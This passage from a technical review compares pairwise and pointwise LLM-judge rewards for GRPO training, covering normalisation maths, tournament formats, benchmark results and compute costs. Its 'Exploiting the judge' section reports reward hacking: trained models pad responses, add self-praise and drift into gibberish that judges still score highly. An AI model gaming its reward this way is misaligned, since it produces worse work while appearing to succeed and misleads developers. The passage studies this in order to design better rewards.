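| Probability of beating R1 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Probability of beating R4 | −0.69 | 1.68 | −0.19 | −0.81 |
| Hard win rate | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Soft win rate | 0.12 | 1.57 | −0.64 | −1.05 |

The hard win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.373, so R1's advantage is 0.5/0.373, or 1.34. The soft win rates are 0.52, 0.76, 0.39 and 0.33. Their mean is also 0.5, but their standard deviation is 0.165. R1 is only 0.02 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.12, while R2's is 1.57.

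Training would therefore push the model mainly toward R1 if the reward is the hard win rate, and mainly toward R2 if it is the soft win rate.

Any consistent ranking of four responses produces the same hard advantages as this one. They would be 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether every preference were 0.99 or 0.51.

The probability rewards depend heavily on the reference. With R4 as the reference, the overall favourite, R1, gets a negative advantage. With R1 as the reference, the rewards are 0.50, 0.48, 0.48 and 0.48, and normalisation turns the 0.02 difference into the largest advantage possible in a group of four.

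With BRPO, R2's advantage is −1 or +1 depending on which response happens to be the reference. These swings partly average out over many prompts. If R1 is the reference, all four responses get −1 and the filter removes the prompt. Over the other three references, the average advantages are 1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1, evenly spaced like those from hard win rates. BRPO in effect gives a noisy estimate of the hard win rate, using one opponent at a time.

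R2 does best on average when each label comes from a single vote. A developer who instead uses the majority of many votes, intending only to reduce noise, may shift the training from R2 toward R1.

### Why pointwise rewards may stop working

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that pointwise scores become less useful as a model improves. Early in training, some responses are clearly bad, and a judge can easily score them lower. Later, most responses are good and their scores bunch together, perhaps between 0.8 and 0.9. The judge's random errors don't shrink along with the differences between scores, so they make up more of the differences that remain.

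If the errors are independent of quality, the variances add:

$$\sigma_{\text{observed}}^2=\sigma_{\text{quality}}^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2.$$

Suppose the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.04. The real differences then have a standard deviation of 0.03 and account for only 36% of the variance in scores.

Zhang and colleagues measured the noise by scoring one group of responses repeatedly. Repeated scores of the same response varied about as much as scores of different responses in a single round. Since the variation within a round already includes the noise, little of it can come from real differences between the responses. But they show this for only one prompt, in a chart without exact values, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't establish how common it is.

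Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the share of noise within a group. But it makes small differences larger, as Wang and colleagues also point out in *Pref-GRPO*, so a group of nearly identical responses influences training as much as a group with large differences.

#### What ArenaRL found

ArenaRL replaces the scores with a ranking. Its judge compares two responses in both orders and adds up the scores it gives each of them. A knockout tournament, which in the researchers' tests worked almost as well as comparing every pair, then ranks the group. A response at rank $k$, counting from 0, gets the reward

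$$r=1-\frac{k}{N-1},$$

where $N$ is the size of the group. For a consistent judge, this equals the hard win rate.

The main test, Open-Travel, has 250 travel-planning requests, many with limits on time or budget. Zhang and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate good solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. The table gives results on Open-Travel and two other kinds of task. The first two columns are win rates against stored answers from strong commercial models, and the last is an average score on three writing benchmarks.

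| Training | Travel planning | Research reports | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 16.4% | 16.7% | 72.2 |
| GRPO with pointwise scores | 16.4% | 25.2% | 73.6 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 80.3 |

GRPO with pointwise scores produced no change in performance on travel planning, as we would expect from Zhang and colleagues' argument. But ArenaRL differed in more than the format of its reward. Its judge read each response's reasoning and its use of tools such as route search, while the pointwise judge read only the final answer. This extra information may partly explain why ArenaRL did better.

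The judge used in training, Qwen3-Max, was also one of the two judges in the travel and research tests. The other judge came from a different company, and the judges' verdicts matched people's 73.9% of the time, so the improvement is unlikely to be due entirely to one judge's bias.

The research result counts only finished reports. The GRPO model finished 17 of 100 and ArenaRL finished 99, so GRPO's 25.2% is based on only 17 reports. Its failure to finish the other 83 is also a serious weakness.

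ArenaRL's win rate on travel planning also rose with group size, from 20.8% with two responses per prompt to 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with sixteen. Even with groups of two, which can supply only a winner and a loser, ArenaRL did better than GRPO with scores.

### Win rates can amplify noise too

Wang and colleagues say one advantage of *Pref-GRPO* is that win rates spread rewards more widely than scores do. A wider spread alone can't help, because GRPO divides it out. Win rates help only if they rank the responses or measure the distances between them more accurately.

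They can also create a spread where no real difference exists. Suppose that four responses are equally good and the judge has to pick a winner in each pair, which it does at random. The win rates then have a typical standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{G-1}},$$

which is 0.29 for a group of four. A perfectly consistent ranking has 0.37, so the random verdicts look almost as decisive as real ones. After normalisation, the two groups have equal influence on training.

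With an even number of responses and no ties, the win rates can't all be equal. For example, four responses would each need 1.5 wins. So the model always receives an update, even when there is nothing to learn. In that case, a pointwise judge can give all four responses a 7, which correctly causes no update. Allowing ties would help a pairwise judge only if it used them, and the judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested on equally good responses seldom did.

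Random errors of this kind mostly cancel out over many prompts, so they slow training, but a systematic bias pushes it in a particular direction. Suppose four responses are equally good but differ in length, and the judge mildly prefers longer ones, adding 0.5 to the log-odds of the longer response in each pair. From longest to shortest, their soft win rates are 0.62, 0.54, 0.46 and 0.38. Because these are evenly spaced, GRPO turns them into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same values that a unanimous ranking by quality would produce.

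One way to preserve the size of the differences is to use soft win rates and subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. For the running example, this gives advantages of 0.02, 0.26, −0.11 and −0.17. With an unbiased judge, a group of equally good responses would get advantages close to zero. None of the methods described here uses this combination, so its effect in practice is unknown.

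### Probabilities against win counts

*RRC* tests the formats more directly, because the same generative judge supplies both the probabilities and the winner labels. Wang and colleagues trained judges on 40,500 human comparisons with written explanations. They used these judges to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, sampling eight responses per prompt.

Their own method rewards each response for the number of wins it gets, either against the other responses in its group or against eight reference responses (anchors) from a fixed model.

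The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-5 compared the trained policy's answers with reference answers. The policy and the judge used in training each had 8 billion parameters.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Pointwise reward model | 33.2% |
| Probability of beating one reference | 35.8% |
| The same, without the judge's reasoning | 35.1% |
| Wins within the group, one vote | 38.7% |
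| Wins against anchors, one vote | 39.4% |
| Wins within the group, eight votes | 40.0% |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 41.3% |

The improvement from 35.8% to 41.3% comes partly from using eight votes per comparison. With one vote, counting wins added 2.9 or 3.6 points. A gain of that size could partly be chance, but counting wins also helped on the other chat benchmarks and with a second policy model, Qwen2.5-7B.

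Removing the judge's written reasoning should make its probabilities less extreme. Doing so hardly changed the result with the larger judge and improved it by one point with a smaller one, so extreme probabilities don't seem to be the main problem.

#### Did the extra comparisons cause the improvement?

Counting wins requires more judge calls than comparing each response with one reference, and more calls usually reduce noise. To control for this, Wang and colleagues gave the probability method the same number of calls, using a judge with 3 billion parameters. Taking the majority of the repeated verdicts gave a win rate of 32.8%, and averaging their probabilities gave 30.1%. Counting wins gave 36.4% when responses were compared within the group and 35.8% when they were compared with anchors.

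They conclude that how comparisons are combined matters more than the amount of computation. The control supports that, but it apparently used the extra calls on the same single reference. Counting wins used seven or eight opponents, which reduces the influence of any one opponent's quirks. The experiment doesn't include a soft win rate, which would average the probabilities over the same opponents and so separate the effect of more opponents from the effect of replacing probabilities with labels.

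#### Cycles and even spacing

If the verdicts within a group form a cycle, Wang and colleagues' method can turn them into a consistent ranking. It goes through the pairs from the most one-sided vote to the least, fixing the order of each pair unless the verdict contradicts the order so far. On AlpacaEval 2, this added 0.6 points with the smaller judge and 1.9 with the larger one.

The final reward depends only on a response's place in this ranking, so the rewards are always evenly spaced. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' requirement that a difference in reward should reflect the difference in quality. In the running example, R1 would be as far ahead of R2 as R2 is ahead of R3, even though the preference is 0.52 for R1 over R2 and 0.90 for R2 over R3.

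### Tournament rewards

Knockout tournaments are another way to turn verdicts into rewards. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search the web and write research reports. For each prompt, the model wrote eight reports, and a judge compared them using five to seven criteria.

In the simplest version, the eight reports form four pairs. Each winner gets a point and goes on to the next round, so the overall winner finishes with 3 points, the runner-up with 2, the losing semi-finalists with 1 each, and the other four with none. The method repeats the tournament with new random pairs, adds up the points, and rescales the totals so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0.

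A knockout tournament rewards the winner more strongly than win rates do. With eight responses, GRPO would give the winner of one tournament an advantage of 2.02 and each first-round loser −0.83. If the responses were instead rewarded by win rate and ranked consistently, the best would get 1.53 and the worst −1.53.

A single knockout tournament is also noisy, because a good report can meet an even better one in the first round. In one logged example, a prompt had two tournaments and the highest total was 3 points. Winning a tournament earns 3 points, so if the logged total is the sum over both, as the method's formula requires, each winner must have lost its first match in the other tournament.

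The table compares the rewards after one and two passes (epochs) through the training data. The scores come from Deep Research Bench, a set of open-ended research tasks.

| Reward | One epoch | Two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one overall score | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, a score for each criterion | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| GDPO, a score for each criterion | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate within the group | 46.3 | 50.6 |
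| Best tournament setting | 52.3 | 55.1 |

After one epoch, the scores were 42.79 for the better GRPO scoring method, 46.25 for win rates and 52.28 for the best tournament. These results fit the view that GRPO gets a better signal from comparing responses than from scoring them.

After two epochs, however, GDPO had caught up with win rates. GDPO is a variant of GRPO that normalises each reward separately before combining them, so a criterion whose scores vary widely doesn't outweigh one whose scores vary little. This suggests that pointwise rewards are weaker partly because of how developers combine scores, and that better normalisation can fix that part of the problem.

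Another baseline, Dr. GRPO, is relevant to the argument about noise because it is a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With a score for each criterion, it did worse than GRPO after both epochs, at 37.0 and 37.5. It should have done much better if that division were the main fault of pointwise rewards. But it may just have learned more slowly, since leaving out the division makes most updates smaller.

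#### How much to trust the best setting

The best tournament results were selected from ten settings, while win rates were tested in only one. The settings varied the number of repeats and whether the judge compared two reports at a time or picked the best two of four. After one epoch, their scores ranged from 41.2 to 52.3 and did not rise steadily with the number of repeats. With pairs, three repeats scored 52.3 and four scored 46.3. After the second epoch, the score with three repeats had fallen to 47.8, below win rates, and the score with four had risen to 55.0.

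Averaged over all ten settings, tournaments scored 47.1 after one epoch and 51.8 after two, only about one point better than win rates each time. Yang and colleagues trained each version once, so some of the variation between settings is probably chance. Picking the best of the ten settings therefore makes tournaments look better than a developer should expect from a setting chosen in advance.

The judge that supplied the rewards, Qwen2.5-72B, also produced the scores in the table, so a model that had learned this judge's quirks would score well. To check for this, Yang and colleagues had another Qwen model that was not used in training score the versions from the end of the first epoch. The tournament versions scored between 38.6 and 43.1, win rates scored 35.5, and GDPO scored 33.5. GRPO with a score for each criterion got 24.2, the lowest of the five scoring methods, although the training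 judge had rated it the highest of them.

Tournaments therefore kept their lead, although a judge from a different family would be a stronger test. The lead was much smaller on HealthBench Professional, a set of medical tasks. The best tournament setting scored 52.5, compared with 51.7 for win rates and 50.6 for the better GRPO scoring method. The other three tournament settings did slightly worse than win rates.

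### Exploiting the judge

A model in training can raise its reward without writing better responses, which researchers call reward hacking. This doesn't require intent, because if longer responses win more often, GRPO trains the model to write longer ones.

Win rates within a group make this kind of drift toward longer responses hard to stop. A response can always gain by being a little longer than the others in its group, whereas padding stops raising a score out of ten once responses reach the top score. The average win rate doesn't reveal the drift.

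#### Length and self-praise

Jia and colleagues checked their writing models' responses for excessive length and for added passages explaining how well the response meets the request. They compared BRPO with GRPO trained on a pointwise reward model. The GRPO model's responses were 45% longer on average, and its self-explanations were seven times as long. The BRPO model's responses were about as long as those of a model trained only by imitation, and contained less self-explanation.

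The pointwise reward model was more accurate on stored pairs, picking the preferred text in 64.7% of creative-writing pairs, compared with 57.5% for the pairwise judge. Yet the model trained on the pointwise rewards soon began to produce gibberish. Accuracy on stored pairs evidently doesn't show how reliable a judge will be when a model is trained to maximize its rewards.

The public benchmark WritingBench also mistakenly gave the gibberish-producing model the highest score of any model tested, 8.87 out of 10, compared with 8.29 for the BRPO model. An in-house reward model that usually agreed with human judgments scored the BRPO model higher, at 3.84 compared with 2.83.

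The difference was smaller when both methods started from a model that had already learned to write by imitation. People compared 166 pairs of texts and preferred neither text in 120 of them. They preferred the BRPO model's text in 28 and the GRPO model's in 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The images in *Pref-GRPO* show the same kind of problem. Training on one pointwise reward led to oversaturated colours, and training on another led to unnaturally dark images, even as the rewards kept rising. Adding two pointwise rewards together reduced the distortion but did not remove it. Wang and colleagues saw no such distortion when they trained on win rates.

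These results seem to conflict with Tripathi and colleagues' finding that a confident or wordy style changes comparisons more often than scores. But the studies differ in more than the format of the reward. In *Writing-Zero*, the pairwise judge wrote a detailed critique before deciding, while the pointwise reward model only produced a number. Tripathi and colleagues' judges didn't write critiques, so the critique may have provided the protection in *Writing-Zero*.

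#### Remedies

Some remedies target the judge. ArenaRL judges each pair of responses in both orders, and RRC randomizes their order, to offset position bias. ArenaRL and Tournament-GRPO also give the judge explicit criteria, which should make it harder for a response to win on style alone. None of the experiments measures how much the criteria contribute.

Other remedies change the opponents. Fixed anchors limit competition within a group, because once a response beats an anchor, beating it by a wider margin earns no extra reward. Padding can still earn reward if the judge prefers longer responses. BRPO's filter helps when the reference has an unusual feature that makes the judge favour or reject it every time.

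Developers often add a reward for following a required format, so the scale of the other rewards matters. In RRC, each win is worth 0.1 and a correct format is worth 1, so a response that wins all seven comparisons gains only 0.7 for its wins. If each win were worth 10, the format would hardly count. Wang and colleagues found that results were stable when a win was worth between 0.05 and 0.5 and got worse above 1.

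### Keeping more than one dimension of preference

A win rate combines everything that affects the judge's preference into one number. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead keeps more than one dimension of preference.

A simple model with two dimensions shows what this can add. Give each response two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and let the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ be

$$u_i v_j-v_i u_j.$$

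If three responses lie evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next with a probability of about 0.70, and the last beats the first. No set of Bradley–Terry strengths can represent this kind of cycle, which is like the one between clarity, accuracy and detail.

Even if a method represents the cycle, all three responses have a win rate of one half, so ordinary GRPO would give each an advantage of zero. To produce a useful reward, the method has to use the dimensions separately before combining them into one advantage per response, with a weight chosen for each dimension.

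## What comparison costs

A round-robin among eight responses takes 28 judge calls, one per pair, while scoring each response separately takes eight. Each comparison includes two responses, so the judge reads 56 responses in the round-robin, seven times as many as in scoring. For a group of $N$, the round-robin takes $N(N-1)/2$ calls, and the judge reads $N-1$ times as many responses as in scoring.

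The table gives the number of calls and the amount of text for the main formats, with each pair judged in one order. The last column gives the number of rounds that must run one after another.

| Format | Calls, group of 8 | Responses read, group of 8 | Calls, group of 16 | Rounds, group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 8 | 8 | 16 | 1 |
| One reference from the group | 7 | 14 | 15 | 1 |
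| Single elimination | 7 | 14 | 15 | 3 |
| Swiss pairing | 12 | 24 | 32 | 3 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 28 | 30 | 6 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 28 | 30 | 4 |
| Groups of four, keeping two | 3 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 56 | 120 | 1 |

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls and the amount of input text for every pairwise format, so the round-robin rises to 56 calls containing 112 responses in total. Scoring avoids this increase because there is no order to swap. Comparing the group against a reference in one order takes eight calls if the reference comes from outside the group, instead of seven.

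### Reasoning, votes and caching

Suppose the instructions and prompt take 500 tokens, each response takes 1,000, and the judge writes 500 tokens of reasoning per call. To score eight responses one at a time, the judge reads 12,000 tokens and writes 4,000. To compare every pair in a round-robin, it reads 70,000 and writes 14,000. Eight votes per pair would multiply both round-robin figures by eight. Writing usually costs more per token than reading, because a model writes one token at a time but can read many at once.

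Caching avoids some of this computation. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, points out that a developer can store a pointwise score and reuse it, whereas a comparison result applies only to the two responses compared. But a model can also save its internal results for the start of a text and reuse them in any call that begins the same way. If a reference response always comes first, the judge processes it only once. For each of the other responses, the judge then processes about as much text as it would to score that response alone, and position bias affects them all equally.

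A round-robin of eight responses benefits less from caching. If the judge sees each pair in only one order, with R1 first in seven calls, R2 first in six and so on, caching reduces the number of responses it processes from 56 to 35. But position bias would then always favour or harm the same responses. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, caching reduces the number from 112 to 64. Caching doesn't reduce the new reasoning the judge generates in each call.

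Running judge calls in parallel saves time but not computation. With enough hardware, all 28 comparisons in a round-robin can run at once, so the judging takes only as long as the slowest call. A knockout needs fewer calls, but each round can't start until the previous one finishes.

### What the cheaper formats give up

With a single reference, the judge never compares the other responses with each other. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues tried this format with a reference that the model wrote by always picking its most probable next token. Their judge scores both responses in each comparison, so they could still rank responses that all beat the reference, but they found that the format missed small differences between those responses.

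In single elimination, a consistent judge needs only seven comparisons to find the best of eight responses, but these aren't enough to rank the rest. In a random draw, the second-best response has a three-in-seven chance of meeting the best before the final, and if they meet in the first round, it finishes level with the worst.

A seeded knockout is meant to prevent this. ArenaRL first compares every response with the reference, which takes seven comparisons, and seeds the responses by score, though a poor reference can still produce poor seeds. In the knockout, which takes another seven comparisons, the top seed meets the bottom seed, the second meets the seventh, and so on. Responses eliminated in the same round are ranked by their average scores so far.

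Double elimination uses its extra comparisons on a second bracket for responses that have lost once. A response is eliminated only after a second loss, so a single wrong verdict does less harm. ArenaRL's version starts with a random draw.

In Swiss pairing, every response stays in for every round. Each round matches responses with the same record, such as one win and one loss. After three rounds, eight responses normally split into one with three wins, three with two, three with one, and one with none. ArenaRL breaks ties by counting the wins of each response's opponents.

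Swiss pairing is well regarded in sport, and *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (2026) cites earlier work showing that it gives the best possible ranking for a given number of matches. It saves more comparisons in larger groups. *SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical search, ranked 150 candidates with 1,500 comparisons per query, instead of the 11,175 in a round-robin. About 700 pairs, or 6%, came out in a different order than in a round-robin. The benchmark used 20 rounds, while a group of eight gets only three.

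Swiss pairing saves few comparisons in very small groups. With four attempts, two Swiss rounds would take four comparisons instead of the six needed to compare every pair. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains coding agents, compares every pair when there are fewer than five attempts and uses Swiss pairing for larger groups.

Adding one item to an existing ranking takes even fewer comparisons. Xu and colleagues' leaderboard method works like a binary search, so on a leaderboard of 20, a new model needs about five opponents instead of 19. A training group consists entirely of new responses, so it has no existing ranking to search.

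The judge can also compare more than two responses in one call. In one version of *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang and colleagues split eight reports into two groups of four. The judge picks two from each group, then two of the four that remain. This takes three calls, but it doesn't rank one finalist above the other or rank the four reports eliminated in the first round. *RewardAnything* (2025) ranks all the responses in a single call. The judge then reads each response only once, but it has to consider the whole group together, and there are many more possible orders to check for position bias.

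### How the formats compared in training

Zhang and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each of five formats, using groups of eight. The table gives average win rates on Open-Travel, their travel-planning test. The call counts include both orders.

| Format | Comparisons | Judge calls | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | – | 16.4% |
| One reference | 7 | 14 | 27.8% |
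| Swiss pairing | 12 | 24 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 28 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 28 | 32.5% |
| Round-robin | 28 | 56 | 32.9% |

Swiss pairing is listed as needing $N \log N$ comparisons, which would be 24 for a group of eight, but three rounds of four matches make only 12. It therefore used fewer comparisons than double elimination and the seeded knockout, which partly explains its lower win rate.

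Zhang and colleagues conclude that the seeded knockout offers the best balance of compute and quality. The evidence is narrower than the averages suggest, because most of the differences on Open-Travel come from one of its five kinds of task, searching for nearby places. Each kind has 50 prompts. On the nearby-places task, the seeded knockout won 69.9% of the time, the round-robin 66.3%, Swiss pairing 43.0% and the single reference 41.3%. On the other four kinds, the seeded knockout averaged 23.2%, slightly below the round-robin (24.5%), Swiss pairing (24.6%) and the single reference (24.4%), which uses the least compute.

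Even seven comparisons per group raised the win rate by 11 points. It may also be better to use extra comparisons to judge a larger group than to rank a smaller one more completely. A seeded knockout of 16 responses takes 30 comparisons, about as many as a round-robin of eight, and ArenaRL reached 41.8% with the knockout. But the model has to write twice as many responses, and for an agent that searches and plans routes, writing them can take more resources than judging them.

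### Measured costs

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaFlow*, measured the cost of several methods on Open-Travel with eight groups of 16 responses. The call counts match those for one training step, so the times are probably for one step too.

| Method | Judge calls | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with separate scores | 128 | 0.29 million | 57 min |
| Pref-GRPO, round-robin | 960 | 3.87 million | 122 min |
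| ArenaRL, seeded knockout | 240 | 1.52 million | 76 min |
| ArenaFlow, seeded knockout | 248 | 1.97 million | 82 min |

The round-robin made 7.5 times as many calls as scoring and used 13 times as many tokens, but took only about twice as long. Other work, such as writing the responses, evidently takes up most of the time, and some of the calls probably ran in parallel. A developer who pays for the judge by the token would see a much larger increase in cost than in time.

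ArenaRL used more tokens per call than Pref-GRPO (about 6,300 versus about 4,000) because its judge also reads the reasoning and tool use behind each answer. The 240 calls count each pair once. Judging each pair in both orders, as ArenaRL's method requires, takes 480 calls.

ArenaFlow's judge picks a winner and identifies the steps that decided the result, which then get extra weight in training. The method also saves useful strategies for later prompts. It used 30% more tokens than ArenaRL and raised the final win rate from 35.9% to 55.4%, so using the reasoning a judge already produces can help more than using its verdict alone.

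#### Knockouts against a round-robin

Yang and colleagues measured training time for groups of eight research reports. The scores are from the end of the first epoch.

| Reward | Listed calls per prompt | Training time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, average of five methods | 8 | 11.5 h | 39.0 |
| One knockout | 7 | 59.7 h | 42.4 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.9 h | 51.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 h | 52.3 |
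| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 h | 46.3 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 88.6 h | 46.3 |

The paper emphasises that three knockouts took 25% fewer calls than the round-robin and scored six points higher. However, four knockouts scored the same as the round-robin when both used 28 calls. The knockouts led by 4.5 points after the second epoch.

Eight calls per prompt is too low an estimate for separate scoring. Three of the five methods in that average score every criterion in a separate call, and each prompt has five to seven criteria. Those methods need 40 to 56 calls per prompt, so the average across all five is between 27 and 37. Scoring therefore used about as many calls as the round-robin, yet training with scores took about an eighth of the time.

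The number of calls can't explain such a large gap, because a single knockout took five times as long as scoring, while three more knockouts added only 13 hours. Longer reports or more web searches during training could account for the rest, so these times are poor evidence of how long comparison itself takes.

#### Checking the formula in RRC

Wang and colleagues give the cost of comparing all $m$ responses in a group as

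$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2}=\mathcal{O}(m\log m),$$

but they also call the cost quadratic. Quadratic is right, because their algorithm goes through every pair. The difference is small for eight responses, where $m\log_2 m$ is 24 and the true count is 28. For 64 responses, the two figures are 384 and 2,016. Sorting methods that need only about $m\log_2 m$ comparisons do exist, but they skip pairs by assuming that the judge's preferences are transitive.

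The paper also presents anchors as the option that needs less compute. With $n$ anchors, a group of $m$ responses takes $mn$ comparisons, so anchors save calls only if $n$ is less than $(m-1)/2$. For a group of eight, the limit is three anchors, but the main experiments used eight anchors. The table lists the resulting call counts alongside the measured training times.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time |
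|---|---|---|
| Pointwise reward model | 8 | 8.2 h |
| Probability of beating one reference | 8 | 10.5 h |
| Wins within the group | 28 | 13.2 h |
| Wins against anchors | 64 | 10.6 h |
| Wins within the group, eight votes | 224 | 15.2 h |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 512 | 11.8 h |

Comparing responses with anchors took less time than comparing them within the group, even though it required more than twice as many calls. Wang and colleagues attribute this to writing the anchors in advance, but that can't be the whole explanation, because comparing within the group needs no anchors. Using anchors may be faster because the judge can compare each response with its anchors as soon as the response is finished, without waiting for the rest of the group.

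Eight votes per pair added only one or two hours. Wang and colleagues ran eight copies of the judge on eight GPUs and overlapped judging with training, so the extra calls mostly ran when the judges would otherwise have been idle. The added hours therefore understate the extra computation.

#### When a cheap format costs more overall

A comparison format that costs less per assessment can cost more overall if training needs more assessments. *WATERFALL* (2026) used tournaments to choose between trained policies, not written responses. One assessment cost \$2.97 with a king-of-the-hill format, \$8.48 with Swiss pairing and \$15.40 with a round-robin. But king of the hill needed six assessments before training could stop, while Swiss pairing needed two, so king of the hill cost more in total. It also produced a weaker policy.

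### What else the same budget would buy

In a round-robin of eight responses, a judge reads each response seven times. It could instead score each response seven times while reading the same amount of text. In the earlier example, where two responses are 5 points apart and the typical error is 5 points, scoring each response once picks the better one 76% of the time. If the errors were independent, averaging seven scores for each response would raise this to 97%.

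Repeated scores from one judge can share a bias, such as a preference for a confident tone, that averaging doesn't remove. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to tell original research proposals from versions with damaged methods. When the models scored each proposal three times, using six calls per pair, they were still 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate than when they compared the two in a single call. The task suits comparison, though, because the two proposals differ mainly in the damaged part.

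*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) found that scoring texts separately, with each score averaged over the judge's token probabilities, tended to work better than prompting for comparisons. It also took less compute, since the averaging needs no extra calls. However, the texts came from social science and, unlike the responses in preference judging, didn't all answer the same prompt.

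Comparing conversations can take many more model calls than rating them. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) needed 32,000 calls to compare conversations on a set of features, but only 2,400 to rate each conversation on all of them. Rating each conversation twice would still take less than a sixth of the calls used for comparison. The ratings needed a more careful prompt, with a defined scale and a warning against giving everything a 5, 6 or 7.

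A developer could also spend the money on a stronger pointwise judge. *Tampered ML* found that extra computation improved every model's accuracy but didn't seem to make up for a weaker model. In RRC, replacing a 3-billion-parameter pointwise reward model with an 8-billion-parameter one raised the trained policy's win rate from 30.5% to 33.2%. Counting wins with a 3-billion-parameter pairwise judge gave 36.4%, but the costs weren't equal, because the pairwise judge made 28 calls with written reasoning and the pointwise model made eight without any.

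Yang and colleagues come closest to an equal-budget test in training, although they don't present it as one. Scoring every criterion separately means reading 40 to 56 responses per prompt, compared with 56 in the round-robin. The round-robin was ahead of these methods after one epoch, but GDPO had caught up with it after two. If GDPO took about as long as the average scoring method, it finished both epochs in about a quarter of the time the round-robin needed for one.

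Wang and colleagues also matched the number of judge calls, but only between two pairwise rewards, so their test doesn't show how well repeated pointwise scoring would work. None of these training studies gives a pointwise judge the full token budget of a round-robin, which could be used to score each response several times or to run a stronger model. The studies show that comparisons can improve training, but not whether they are the best use of that budget.

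## Generative reward models trained on pairs

Many generative judges that supply rewards are themselves trained by reinforcement learning. They can be trained on the same pairs and winner labels as Bradley–Terry reward models, although these labels include no reasoning for the judge to imitate.

### Rewarding the verdict

The judge reads a prompt and two responses, one of which a person preferred, and writes several judgements, each with some reasoning and a verdict. In the basic version that Feng and colleagues describe, a judgement earns 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then calculates each judgement's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If six of eight judgements are right, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right judgements get an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73. The update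 makes every token of the right judgements more likely, including the reasoning. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the pair provides no training signal.

Nobody grades the reasoning, so a judgement that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason earns as much as a careful one.

This reward also trains the judge to pick the response that most readers prefer, however small the majority. Suppose 60% of readers prefer R1 in pairs of a certain kind. A judge that always picks R1 receives an average reward of 0.60, while a judge that picks R1 in 60% of its runs receives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. Training therefore pushes the share of runs that pick R1 toward 100%, and that share is no longer a usable estimate of how many readers prefer R1. The squared-error reward that Li and colleagues used avoids this problem.

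### The Writing-Zero judge

Jia and colleagues built their judge for creative writing from Qwen3-32B-Base, a model with no instruction training. They started with 30,000 pairs of Chinese texts and used a scalar reward model to select about 10,000 in which the preferred text scored high and well above the other.

Before reinforcement learning, Jia and colleagues trained their judge on examples of the format. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 1,000 pairs in both orders, writing principles and then a critique for each pair. It gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time. They kept only the 500 pairs that it judged correctly in both orders, which gave them 1,000 judgements for training.

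The judge ends each critique by scoring both texts from 0 to 10, without knowing which one people chose. If $S_c$ is the score of the chosen text and $S_r$ that of the rejected one, the reward is 1 when $S_c$ is higher, −1 when $S_r$ is higher and 0 for a tie. A separate reward depends on whether both scores are within range.

The margin term reduces the reward for a narrow win. If the chosen text leads by less than 2 points, the reward is

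$$\frac{S_c-S_r}{2},$$

so a lead of half a point earns 0.25. Jia and colleagues added this to make the judge more sensitive to fine differences between texts. However, a wrong verdict always costs a full point, however narrow the gap. If readers prefer a text with probability $p$, giving it a lead of $g$ points, up to 2, earns $pg/2-(1-p)$ on average. This is highest at a lead of 2, whether $p$ is 0.52 or 0.90. The gap between the scores is therefore a poor measure of how strongly readers prefer the winner.

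The correction for position bias adjusts the advantages. If 60 of 100 judgements in a batch favour the text shown first, it multiplies the advantages of correct verdicts for the first text by 40/50, or 0.8, and those of correct verdicts for the second text by 60/50, or 1.2. The judge began with a bias toward the second text. Reinforcement learning alone moved its average close to an even split, but the correction made the split steadier from batch to batch. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (Zou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the bias more directly in judges of image-based conversations by adding a bonus when the judge is right in both orders.

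Jia and colleagues also skipped pairs on which the judgements were all correct or all wrong. Late in training this removed more than 95% of the pairs, and finding enough usable ones became so slow that they stopped training early. Eight votes per pair raised the finished judge's accuracy on creative writing from 57.5% to 59.2%, compared with 53.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### What different judges output

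Generative judges differ in how many responses they read and in what they report. The table covers the main designs.

| Judge | Responses read | Output | Source of a preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | Two | Label, no reasoning | Token probability |
| RM-R1, Reward Reasoning Models, J1 (pairwise form) | Two | Reasoning, then a verdict | Repeated votes |
| Writing-Zero judge | Two | Critique, then two scores | Repeated votes |
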